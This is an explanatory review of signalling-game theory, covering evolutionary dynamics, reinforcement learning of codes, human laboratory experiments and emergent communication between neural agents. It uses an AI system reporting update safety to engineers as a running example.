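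Some of the models could send vague messages when the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

How much the messages conveyed also depended on the receiver. When the researchers had the receiver use only a general numerical representation of the text, instead of reading the stated numbers, the same messages looked almost like babbling. A receiver who took the numbers at face value would have chosen an action too high by exactly the bias, as the sender wanted. The fitted receiver avoided both errors because it had examples of what each model said and what was true.

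## How selection in a population produces signalling conventions

A shared language, an agreed order of messages and a dislike of lying all bring meaning in from outside the game. Evolutionary game theorists study whether a code could arise without any of these. They replace the two reasoning players with large populations in which successful strategies become more common. Huttegger points out that members of such a population don't need common knowledge or a sense of what is salient, and may know very little about the game.

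Strategies can spread because animals that use them have more offspring, or because people copy others who are doing well. In a population version of the server example, many AI systems and many engineers meet at random, one pair for each update. Developers model new systems on those that got good results, and engineers copy successful colleagues.

### The replicator dynamics

Call the senders' strategies S₁, S₂ and so on, and the receivers' strategies R₁, R₂ and so on. Let xᵢ be the share of senders who use Sᵢ, and yⱼ the share of receivers who use Rⱼ. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, use the standard equations for how these shares change, known as the *replicator dynamics*:

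dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[W(Sᵢ) − W(S)]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[W(Rⱼ) − W(R)]

- dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which the share of senders using Sᵢ changes.
- W(Sᵢ) is the average payoff of Sᵢ against the current mix of receivers.
- W(S) is the average payoff of all senders, so a strategy spreads if it does better than average and declines if it does worse.
- The factor xᵢ reflects copying. A strategy with more users has more to copy from, and a strategy with no users can never appear.

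For example, if 10% of senders use a strategy that averages 0.7 while senders as a whole average 0.5, that strategy's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02, or two percentage points per unit of time. The second equation works the same way for receivers.

When senders and receivers have identical payoffs, the average payoff rises as long as the strategies' shares of the populations keep changing. The populations therefore can't cycle endlessly, as they can in rock-paper-scissors, and must approach a *rest point*, where the shares stop changing. Some rest points are unstable, meaning the populations can end up elsewhere after a slight disturbance.

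### Two equally likely states

Suppose safe and unsafe updates are equally common, and the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Let y₁ be the share of engineers who read messages straight and y₂ the share who read them in reverse, while the rest ignore them. The AI systems then have these average payoffs:

| AI's strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports straight | 1/2 + (y₁ − y₂)/2 |
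| Reports in reverse | 1/2 − (y₁ − y₂)/2 |
| Always sends the same message | 1/2 |

The engineers' payoffs depend in the same way on the shares of AI systems that report straight and in reverse.

In a babbling population, engineers ignore the messages, the AIs' messages don't depend on the state, and everyone averages 1/2. Suppose that a few AI systems that report the state accurately join the AI population, and a few engineers who take messages at face value join the engineer population. These newcomers also average 1/2 when they meet natives. Native engineers ignore the new AIs' reports, and new engineers who act on a native AI's message are right half the time. But newcomers get 1 when they meet each other, so if they make up a share ε of each population, they average 1/2 + ε/2, while the natives still average 1/2. The newcomers become more common, which increases their advantage, and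 babbling breaks down.

Nobody has to match the newcomers in advance. As long as each code has a few users, the more common code grows relative to the other. If most of the AI newcomers report straight while most of the engineers read in reverse, each population adapts to the other until the majority in one of them switches codes. The only exceptions are perfectly balanced starting points, and Huttegger proves that a starting point chosen at random has probability zero of being one.

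A signalling system is stable because it is a strict equilibrium, so a few newcomers with any other strategy do worse and die out. The population is also at a rest point when every AI reports straight and every engineer reads the reports in reverse. Everyone then gets a payoff of 0, and the rest point lasts only as long as no other strategy is present.

Selection therefore leads to a perfect code without any prior language, but which code emerges depends on the starting point. By symmetry, half of all starting points lead to a code in which "safe" means unsafe.

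### Three states and the square of partial pooling

In 1996, Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He later took this back in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, partly because populations don't always reach a signalling system in the game with three equally likely states. Huttegger and colleagues simulated that game from random starting points. Most populations reached a signalling system, but about 4.7% ended in partial pooling, where the average payoff is 2/3.

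To see how this can last, imagine a population of sextons and, in place of Revere, a population of riders. Every sexton hangs one lantern whether the attack comes by land or by sea. If the troops stay home, some sextons hang no lanterns and others hang two. Every rider who sees no lanterns or two lanterns goes home. Some riders who see one lantern warn "by land" and others warn "by sea".

The riders are always right when the troops stay home, and each is right about one of the two kinds of attack, so everyone averages 2/3. This holds for any share of sextons who use two lanterns for "home" and any share of riders who take one lantern to mean "land". If we plot these two shares along the sides of a square, every point in the square is an equilibrium.

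At a corner of the square, everyone in each population behaves alike. Suppose all the sextons hang no lantern when the troops stay home, and all the riders take one lantern to mean "land". Nobody uses two lanterns, so newcomers can use them to mean "sea" while keeping one lantern for "land" and none for "home". A newcomer and a native understand each other about "home" and "land", so they average 2/3, the same as two natives. Two newcomers get 1, so their code spreads. All four corners are unstable for this reason, although a different signalling system invades each.

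Inside the square, newcomers can no longer use the spare signal without penalty. Suppose half the sextons use two lanterns for "home" and half the riders take one lantern to mean "sea". A newcomer sexton who hangs two lanterns for an attack by sea sends every native rider home, and one who hangs a single lantern for an attack by land misleads half of them. Newcomers therefore average only 1/2 against natives. They still get 1 with each other, but they rarely meet while they are few.

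The next table shows what share of both populations the newcomers must make up before they do better than the natives. The two native populations are mixed in the same proportions.

| Mix among the natives | Newcomers' payoff against natives | Share newcomers need |
|---|---|---|
| All alike (a corner) | 0.67 | Any |
| 90% to 10% | 0.63 | More than 1/12 |
| Half and half (the centre) | 0.50 | More than 1/4 |

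Huttegger and colleagues calculated that small groups of outsiders die out everywhere in the square's interior, so their simulated populations settle there rather than just slowing down before eventually leaving. Huttegger and the economist Christina Pawlowitsch separately proved that the same thing can happen with any larger number of equally likely states.

There are nine such squares, as *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* notes, because any of the three signals can cover any of the three pairs of states. (Huttegger and colleagues count three, one for each pair of states.)

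### Drift and the secret handshake

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if any small group of newcomers does worse than the natives, and *neutrally stable* if no small group does better. Karl Wärneryd proved in 1993 that signalling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies in Lewis's game when there are as many signals as states. He also showed that they are the only neutrally stable ones if everyone in the same role behaves alike.

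That condition excludes the interior of the square, where people in the same role behave differently. In *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, Pawlowitsch (2008) drops it and works out exactly which strategies are neutrally stable. An earlier version, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006), describes the result in terms of ambiguity. One signal can stand for two states, as "bank" does in English, and two signals can stand for one state. But two signals can't both stand for the same two states, and no signal can go unused while receivers never infer some state. The interior of the square passes this test, but the corners fail it because nobody hangs two lanterns and no rider ever warns "by sea".

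Pawlowitsch wanted to explain some simulations by Martin Nowak and David Krakauer. The simulated populations started with random habits and developed a common code, but some signals went unused and others had more than one meaning.

Neutral stability doesn't guarantee that a code will last. Inside the square, every mix of natives has the same payoff, so nothing reverses random changes in the mix. Biologists call these changes *drift*. Huttegger argues that small changes can eventually carry the population to a corner, where a signalling system can take over. Drift can't undermine a signalling system in this way, because individuals who depart from it get a lower payoff.

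Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel developed a similar argument in 1993. They tested whole sets of equilibria. A set fails if drift can take the population to a point where newcomers can invade. When interests coincide, only sets with efficient outcomes pass.

Demichelis and Weibull's argument about honesty relies on a mechanism that Arthur Robson described in 1990 and called the "secret handshake". A few mutants send a signal that nobody else uses, switch to the better equilibrium with anyone who returns it, and otherwise behave like the natives. The mutants do as well as natives when they meet natives and better when they meet each other, so they spread.

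The handshake needs a signal that the natives don't already use. Drift can supply one in Lewis's game, because a sexton who has two signals for "home" loses nothing by dropping one of them. It can't supply one in Heller's example, where four messages are sent at random and selection keeps all of them in use. Even where drift works, it may take a very long time in a large population, because chance events tend to cancel out.

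### When the alarming state is rare

Babbling can persist even in the two-state game when one state is more likely than the other. This matters for reports that might lead an overseer to shut a system down, because the alarming state is usually rare.

Skyrms gives an example in which one state occurs 90% of the time. In the server example, this means nine updates in ten are safe, and every engineer installs every update. Half the AI systems always send "safe" and the other half always send "unsafe". Everyone gets an average payoff of 0.9 without any communication.

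A few AI systems that report accurately do no better or worse than the rest, because the engineers ignore them. But a few engineers who start to act on the messages do much worse than the other engineers. They average 0.5 against the native systems, since they block half of the updates for no good reason. When both states were equally likely, native engineers also averaged 0.5, so newcomers could become established. Here native engineers average more than 0.5 by always acting as if the likelier state holds.

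If a share ε of the AI systems report accurately, an engineer who acts on the messages averages 0.5 + 0.5ε. That exceeds 0.9, the average from ignoring the messages, only if ε is above 80%. In general, if the likelier state has probability p, acting on the messages is better than ignoring them only if the share of accurate systems is above 2p − 1.

False alarms keep this equilibrium stable. If every native system always sent "safe", the message "unsafe" would be unused, so newcomers could signal with it. An engineer who heeded it would do no worse with the natives and would gain from the newcomers. This supports Tong's advice that designers keep requests for oversight rare.

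Signalling systems remain stable however unequal the probabilities of the two states are, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Huttegger's simulations suggest that when one state is almost certain, nearly as many starting points lead to babbling as to a signalling system. The average loss from babbling is then small if mistakes in the two states are equally serious.

The states that signals describe often aren't equally likely. Skyrms points out that predators may be rare, but an animal that ignores them will not last long. The pressure to get a state right depends on its probability multiplied by what is at stake. Suppose 10% of updates are unsafe, and blocking an unsafe update is worth nine times as much as installing a safe one. Then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, and selection works as if the two states were equally likely.

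Higher stakes don't always help, though. If blocking an unsafe update is worth a hundred times as much as installing a safe one, an engineer who blocks everything averages 10 out of a possible 10.9. The natives again do well without listening, so babbling can persist, this time with blocking as the default.

An overseer may also have a cautious option that works tolerably well in either state, such as running each update on a spare machine first. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, call this a "hedgehog" strategy, because a hedgehog rolls into a ball whatever the threat. They gave receivers a third action with a payoff of H in every state. With two equally likely states, some populations abandoned signalling for this action once H was above 0.5, the average payoff from guessing. This happens for much the same reason as before, since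 a receiver who ignores every message now gets H.

The two effects interact. When H was high, making one state somewhat more likely did not reduce signalling at first. Signalling was most common when the probability of the likelier state equalled H.

Brusse and Bruner also let the two populations change at different speeds. Slowing the receivers made signalling more likely, because the senders had time to adapt to the few receivers who were listening. Slowing the senders made babbling more likely, because the receivers stopped responding to messages before enough senders had become informative. This result is encouraging if developers can change AI systems, the senders, faster than engineers, the receivers, change their habits.

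Newcomers who use a signalling system also spread more easily if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Skyrms considers a single population whose members are equally likely to be sender or receiver, with one state occurring 80% of the time. The natives always act as if that state holds, which earns them 0.8 on average. Half of them always send one signal, and the other half always send the other. Against natives, a rare newcomer averages 0.8 as a sender and 0.5 as a receiver, or 0.65 overall, but it gets 1 with another newcomer. If newcomers meet their own kind a fraction r of the time, they do better than the natives when r + 0.65(1 − r) is above 0.8, which requires r to be above 3/7, or about 43%. Skyrms also finds that babbling becomes unstable at a value of r between 40% and 50%. A company could arrange such meetings by having a few trained engineers work only with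 systems known to report accurately.

### What mutation changes

In the replicator dynamics, strategies spread only by copying. In reality, a developer may try a new way of reporting, and an engineer may heed a warning out of curiosity. Huttegger and colleagues add such *mutation* by letting a fraction e of all new copies take a random strategy instead. With n sender strategies, the equation for senders becomes

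dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(1 − e)W(Sᵢ) − W(S)] + (e/n)W(S).

The factor 1 − e appears because only that fraction of the copies are faithful. The last term adds the mutants, spread evenly over all n strategies. The equation for receivers changes in the same way.

With two equally likely states and a mutation rate of 1%, both signalling systems survive, with about 98.7% of each population using the prevailing code. The many babbling equilibria are reduced to one, which is unstable and in which all the strategies are equally common.

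To see why, suppose one code gets ahead of the other at this point by a small margin d in both populations. Selection widens the gap at a rate of (1 − e)d/4, because each population adapts to the other. Mutation closes it at a rate of ed/2, because it replaces strategies at random. The two rates are equal when 1 − e = 2e, so babbling becomes stable only when e reaches 1/3, meaning that a third of all new copies are random.

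With three equally likely states, mutation seems to eliminate partial pooling too. Huttegger and colleagues analysed one of the squares together with the four signalling systems that can invade its corners. At a mutation rate of 1%, the square shrinks to an unstable point near its centre, but populations leave this point more than a hundred times as slowly as they leave babbling in the two-state game. In simulations of the full game with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every population ended up close to a signalling system.

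*Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* later used a simplified version of the dynamics to prove that the points that replace the squares are unstable for small mutation rates. It found no stable outcomes other than the signalling systems in its calculations, but did not prove that no others exist.

Mutation helps less when the states are not equally likely. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) studied this case with two states. Skyrms reports that if senders and receivers have the same small mutation rate, babbling is unstable when the probability of the more likely state is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79, and stable above it. A little experimentation is therefore enough to get communication started if three in four updates are safe, but it may not be if nine in ten are.

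The result also depends on how often receivers mutate relative to senders. If receivers mutate twice as often, babbling is unstable however rare the alarming state is. Senders benefit from using a code only if some receivers respond to it, and mutation among receivers keeps a few who do in the population. An organisation could imitate this by having some engineers investigate every warning, even when most past warnings have been worthless.

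These conclusions depend on the kind of disturbance added. Selection has no effect along a line or square of equilibria with equal payoffs, so even a very weak force can decide where the population goes. Uniform mutation favours signalling, but Huttegger and colleagues note that a bias towards conformity would have quite different effects. In a babbling population with two equally likely states, newcomers who signal and make up a share ε of the population gain only ε/2. If people prefer to copy the majority, a fixed disadvantage for being unusual, however small, will eliminate the newcomers when they are rare enough.

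### Small populations and changing codes

The replicator dynamics assume an infinite population, but a company may have only a hundred engineers. Huttegger and colleagues also simulated populations of fixed size using the *Moran process*. At each step, one sender's strategy and one receiver's strategy are copied, and common or successful strategies are more likely to be chosen. Each copy replaces the strategy of a randomly chosen member of the same population. The table shows how often the three-state game led to a signalling system or, in simulations with mutation, to something close to one.

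| Senders, and receivers | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

In small populations, good strategies can die out by chance before they spread. Without mutation they never return, and populations of 100 sometimes ended up with codes worse than partial pooling. More mutation made signalling more common but less accurate. The successful populations averaged a payoff of about 0.98 with 1% mutation and 0.905 with 5%.

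Given enough time, random changes in strategy can lead even a finite population to an efficient code. In *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) study a fixed number of individuals who both send and receive. From time to time, each copies the most successful individual or, with a small probability, changes strategy at random. As that probability approaches zero, the population spends almost all of its time with everyone using the same efficient code. The theorem doesn't specify how long the population takes to reach such a code.

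However, the population does not keep the same code forever. Every efficient code recurs in the long run, which Fox and colleagues compare to change in human languages. With three states and three signals, symmetry implies that each of the six perfect codes prevails for a sixth of the time. An engineer who learned the code and came back much later might find everyone communicating perfectly but using "safe" to mean something else.

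## Learning a code from reward: simple learners and people in the laboratory

Selection works on whole populations, but one AI system and one engineer who deal with each other every day could also arrive at a code by trial and error, each repeating what has worked before. The best-known model of such learning is named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. A Roth-Erev learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the total reward that option has brought so far. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the partner's strategy, or even that there is a partner.

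### An urn for every state and every signal

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) describes the model with urns. In the server example, the AI has one urn for safe updates and one for unsafe updates. Each urn starts with two balls, marked A and B for the two available signals. The engineer has one urn for each signal, and each starts with a ball marked "install" and a ball marked "block".

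When an update arrives, the AI draws a ball at random from the urn for the update's actual state and sends the signal written on the ball. The engineer draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and takes the action written on it. Both put their balls back. If the action was right, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn; otherwise the urns stay as they were.

With two equally likely states, the chance of success in the first round is 1/2. Suppose the first success comes when the update is safe, the AI sends A and the engineer installs. The AI's "safe" urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the engineer's A urn holds two "install" balls and one "block" ball. The next round can succeed in four ways:

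| State and signal | Chance of state | Chance of signal | Chance of right action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 16/72 |
| Safe, B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6/72 |
| Unsafe, A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/72 |
| Unsafe, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/72 |

The products add up to 37/72, or about 51.4%, so one success raises the chance of success by only 1/72. If the second success comes from using B for an unsafe update, the chance rises to 5/9. If it comes from using A for an unsafe update, the chance falls back to 1/2, because A is now equally associated with both states.

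Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the AI's "safe" urn, and c and d the numbers in its "unsafe" urn. The engineer's urns hold matching numbers, because every success adds one ball on each side. The chance of success is then

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The chance never drops below 1/2. If ad is larger than bc, the balls favour using A for "safe", and if it is smaller, they favour the reverse code. If they are equal, the signals carry no information and the pair is babbling.

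### What the theorems guarantee

Argiento and colleagues prove that in this game the share of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1. The learners are equally likely to settle on either of the two codes.

Babbling, where ad equals bc and there is no average tendency towards either code, is the main place the learners might get stuck. But random draws soon tip the balance slightly one way, and from then on the learners move away from babbling on average. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, but the changes shrink slowly enough that the learners don't come to rest partway.

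Learning a code this way takes many rounds. Even after ten successes in each state, all with the same code, the chance of success is only about 85%. Argiento and colleagues mention a quicker method, in which the sender picks an arbitrary code and keeps to it while the receiver learns it. The two must know in advance which of them will adapt, but the designers of an AI system could decide this.

Both learners also have to find out whether they succeeded. An engineer who blocks an update may never discover whether it was safe. In the model of *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025), agents get no feedback on success and instead learn which signals and meanings tend to occur together. Conventions still form because of small random differences between individuals.

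The guarantee seems to fail when one state is more likely than the other. Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which the receiver comes to ignore the signals and always takes the action that suits the more likely state. If nine in ten updates are safe, about nine in ten of the early successes add an "install" ball to one of the engineer's urns, whichever signal the AI sent. Both urns can fill with "install" balls before the signals mean anything.

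With three equally likely states, their simulations sometimes ended in partial pooling. But the urns change so slowly that the simulations couldn't show whether the learners would eventually have escaped it, and the paper left the question open.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, answered it for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They prove that the expected payoff rises on average from round to round and therefore converges, but it can converge to less than the maximum. On average, the urns follow an equation like the replicator dynamics, with pairings of states and signals in place of strategies.

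The codes that learners settle on can have synonyms (several signals for one state) and ambiguous signals (one signal for several states). Hu and colleagues prove that learners have a positive probability of ending with any code in which every state and every signal is in use and no state with several signals shares any of them with another state.

Partial pooling in the lantern game meets both conditions. It has one ambiguous lantern and two synonyms for "home". With five states and five signals, a code with one ambiguous signal and one pair of synonyms succeeds 80% of the time. In a run that ends with such a code, every pairing of state and signal outside the code succeeds only finitely many times, so the learners never correct it.

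*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) cites this paper as showing that reinforcement learners converge to the most informative equilibrium, which is more than it proves. Argiento and colleagues did prove this for two equally likely states and two signals. For larger games, Hu and colleagues prove that the payoff converges, but that it can converge to less than the best possible payoff. They don't say how often that happens.

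### Learners whose interests differ

Condorelli and Furlan's own simulations use a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does. The state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six messages, and the receiver has 11 actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The receiver loses the square of the gap between the action and the state. The sender's loss is calculated the same way, except that a fixed bias is first added to the state.

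Each learner keeps an estimate of the reward from every option in every situation it can face. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments, less often over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Most runs ended in an equilibrium or very close to one, typically within a million rounds.

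The next table shows the best equilibrium at each level of bias, calculated from the payoffs. Information ranges from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation).

| Bias | How the best equilibrium groups the states, from the lowest up | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each state separately | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | One, two and three states | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two and four states | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | One and five states | 0.25 |
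| Above 0.3 | All six together (babbling) | 0 |

At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners' messages carried as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium. They dropped to the second-best when the bias was high enough that the sender hardly cared which of the two they played. At biases below 0.1, they did worse relative to the best equilibrium. They revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already fallen to the grouping worth 0.56, although full revelation was still an equilibrium. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

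People and the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* revealed more than the best equilibrium allows, but these learners didn't, perhaps because they started without a language and so had no habit of using one literally.

In one variation, low states were more common than high ones. The receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation.

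Not every learning method reliably reaches an equilibrium. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests several methods on games with two states, two messages and two actions, and reports full convergence in some classes of game but only partial convergence in others. Even with full convergence, the equilibrium may be one in which the sender's message reveals nothing.

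### Learning the parts of a message

Most useful reports have parts, such as "the database update is unsafe". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) shows that ordinary urn learners don't learn the parts. In the paper's example, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit, each equally often. One sender reports the garment and another reports the colour. The receiver has an urn for each pair of words and learns to identify the outfit perfectly.

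Now suppose the second sender forgets the word "red" and says "rouge" instead. A person who didn't know the new word would still understand "dress". The urn learner has no urn for "dress" and "rouge" together, so it has to guess among all four outfits. Identifying one of four outfits takes two bits. The new word comes up half the time, so the urn learner loses one bit on average. A receiver who understood each word separately would lose only half a bit.

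Freeborn proposes two remedies. In the simpler one, the receiver has one urn for each word and, after a success, adds a ball to the urn for each word it heard. If it then drew from the two urns combined, it would choose the right outfit only half the time, because "red" also goes with the red suit and "dress" with the blue dress. It therefore needs a rule that strongly favours the option with the most balls.

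The other receiver learns about whole messages and their parts together. It keeps what it knows about "dress" only if it assumes the unfamiliar word is unrelated to the familiar one. If it treats every message containing a new word as entirely new, it loses the full bit again.

Both remedies work in Freeborn's simulations, so the failure comes from what the standard model lets the receiver remember, not from learning by reward itself. An engineer who had only memorised which whole reports to act on would have the same problem as the standard receiver whenever the AI changed a word.

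### People who start with meaningless signals

Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (1998), in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*, tested whether people can develop a shared code from messages that start with no meaning. In the simplest version, six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds, with new random pairs each round. There were two equally likely states, two actions and two messages, A and B. A correct action gave each partner a 70% chance of winning a dollar.

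The researchers took care that the letters wouldn't suggest a code. The first action was right for the second state and the second action for the first state, so a participant who linked A with "first" could take it to mean either the first state or the first action. After each round, everyone saw which states all the senders had faced and which messages they had sent. Blume and colleagues give the success rates, averaged over 15 repetitions of the experiment:

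| Round | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

The participants began at chance, and in 11 of the 15 repetitions every pair succeeded in the last round. In three further repetitions, the researchers gave each participant private labels for the messages, which removed any remaining hint. The success rate again started at chance and reached 100% by round 20.

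People learned much faster than urn learners would. Even a pair of urn learners that had succeeded with the same code in all of the first 19 rounds would have at most about an 84% chance of success in round 20. But the participants could also learn from the whole group's history.

The participants could have used that history better. Blume and colleagues point out that a group could settle on a code almost at once if senders in the first state always sent the message that had been most common in that state so far, and those in the second state sent the other. The participants improved only gradually, which shows that they weren't all doing this. Blume and colleagues suggest that new teams might benefit from being taught such rules.

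When the researchers withheld the group's history, people made much less progress in 20 rounds. More rounds can partly make up for the missing history. In a later experiment by Bruner, O'Connor, Rubin and Huttegger, which Blume and colleagues also review, participants learned only what had happened in their own pair in the current round. With two equally likely states, about 80% of pairs succeeded by round 60.

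Groups did worse in harder games. A full code emerged in four of eight sessions when one state was much more likely than the other, and in only three of ten when there were three equally likely states. These are also the games in which simple learners can fail. But the unsuccessful groups hadn't settled into partial pooling, and they might have improved with more time.

A small group's code can be hard for outsiders to use, even when it consists of ordinary words. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which Weber and Camerer had pairs of students describe pictures of offices to each other for 20 rounds. The descriptions shrank from several sentences to a word or two. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name who had taught them both. When the researchers then merged groups by moving a person into another pair, the newcomer had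 no idea who Uday Rao was. The merged groups improved over ten more rounds but did not reach the original pairs' speed.

### Conventions made on the spot

In all these cases, meaning builds up over many rounds. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) found in *Instantaneous Conventions* that people can also create a convention in a single round and reverse it in the next.

Their participants, 22 students, played a computer game with three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. The sender could see inside the boxes and place one or two tokens on them. The receiver saw the tokens and used one or two axes to open boxes. Both wanted to find as many bananas as possible and avoid the scorpions. The students played 64 rounds with changing partners and swapped roles halfway through.

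The obvious convention is to put tokens on bananas, and senders did this 98% of the time when there were two bananas and two tokens. In another case there were two bananas, two axes and only one token, and both players could see how many bananas there were. A token on a banana would reveal only one of them, while a token on the scorpion would reveal both. Senders usually marked the scorpion, so a token that had meant "open this" now meant "don't open this".

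The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas and one token. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which senders and receivers took part on different days and nobody learned the results.

| Situation | First experiment | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes, both players know the number of bananas | 91% | 56% |
| Two axes, a wall hides the number from the receiver | 48% | 23% |
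| One axe, both players know the number of bananas | 32% | 38% |

The wall removed the receiver's reason to read the token as marking the odd one out, and senders adjusted to that even though what they could see and what they wanted had not changed. With only one axe, the receiver could collect only one banana anyway, so most senders went back to marking a banana.

Learning from reward can't easily explain this. An urn learner would need separate urns for each kind of scene and would start by guessing in every one. In the first experiment, marking the scorpion was the most common choice the first time it made sense, and it didn't become significantly more common later. Misyak and colleagues conclude that the players worked out which convention was most sensible given what both knew, a process they call *joint inference*.

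Feedback may still have helped. Senders marked the scorpion much less often in the second experiment, and receivers interpreted the token that way only 45% of the time. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so feedback alone may not explain the drop.

The tokens also had more natural meaning than the letters A and B. When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95% of the time. The players therefore started with an obvious convention and could see a reason to reverse it. They were all students at the same university, and each could reasonably expect the others to see the same reason.

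## Neural agents trained together, and what happens when strangers meet

An urn learner keeps a separate record for every state and every signal, so it can handle only a few of each. A neural network can learn to send messages about photographs or a long series of events. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make choices that led to reward more likely. Two networks that share a reward and a channel can develop a code from scratch through this training. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), two networks with no parameters in common develop one while foraging together. But many pairs never start to communicate, even when both would gain from it.

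### Why neither agent learns first

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe why it is hard for agents to learn to communicate. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise the sender learns not to send it again. The receiver has no reason to attend to messages that don't yet help. In this *joint exploration problem*, each agent has to try the right behaviour while the other happens to be trying the matching one.

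A small game from the same paper shows how little feedback the agents get. Each of two agents sees a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. The first sends a one-bit message, and the second then chooses 1 or 2. Both get 1 if the sum of the two numbers and the choice is even, and −1 if it's odd. The second agent needs to know the first agent's number. Until it does, either choice is right half the time, so its average reward is 0. The first agent also averages 0 whichever message it sends, so on average neither agent can learn from the rewards what to change.

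Babbling can persist even when one agent starts to make slight use of the channel, because the other agent won't always learn from it. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out that this happens when one action is clearly best without communication. The receiver should then ignore messages that are only slightly informative, as engineers did in the populations where unsafe updates were rare.

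Researchers often add a small reward for behaving unpredictably to keep agents exploring. This makes matters worse because it pushes the sender back towards random messages, which is where babbling starts.

### Gradients, extra rewards and later methods

Foerster and colleagues' remedy was to train the two networks almost as if they were one. When a network makes an error, training works backwards through it to calculate how each internal number contributed, and the result is called the *gradient*. In their method, DIAL, this calculation continues from the receiver's network through the channel and into the sender's. The sender then learns in which direction to change a message, instead of learning only whether the message it tried worked. Messages have to be continuous numbers during training, but added noise pushes them towards two extremes so that the agents can round them to 0 or 1 afterwards.

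In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to tell the other what it was, one bit at a time. Agents trained with DIAL invented a binary code for the ten digits, while agents that learned their messages by trial and error failed. Another test used a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only by leaving a light bulb on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, all the methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 attempts. With four, trial-and-error learners with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

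DIAL needs access to both networks' internals during training. This is possible when one developer trains both agents, but not when an agent is communicating with a human engineer, because training can't pass gradients through a person.

Eccles and colleagues kept the agents separate and gave them extra rewards for using the channel. The sender earned a reward for messages that varied overall but were fairly predictable from what it had seen. The receiver earned one for acting differently than it would have if the messages had been blank. Each reward was meant to give the *other* agent something to learn from.

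They tested this on two tasks. In the first, the sender and the receiver each saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. The table shows how many of 50 training runs led to useful communication.

| Extra rewards | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
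|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For listening | 88% | 64% |
| For signalling | 98% | 84% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

The timing supports their explanation. The sender's potential gain from the channel rose before the receiver's with only the listening reward, and after it with only the signalling reward. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, which other researchers had proposed, didn't help on either task. A sender can influence a receiver even if its messages are unrelated to what it sees.

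The zero in the first row is surprising. When the receiver knows nothing about the sender's digit, all ten guesses are about equally good, so even a slightly informative message should be worth using. Yet the agents kept babbling in all 50 runs, presumably because the gain from such a message was too small for them to detect.

The extra rewards only get communication started. In Treasure Hunt, agents often settled for a poor code in which the finder reported on a single tunnel and left its partner to search the others. This resembles the partial pooling in the lantern game. The rewards also leave the choice of labels to chance.

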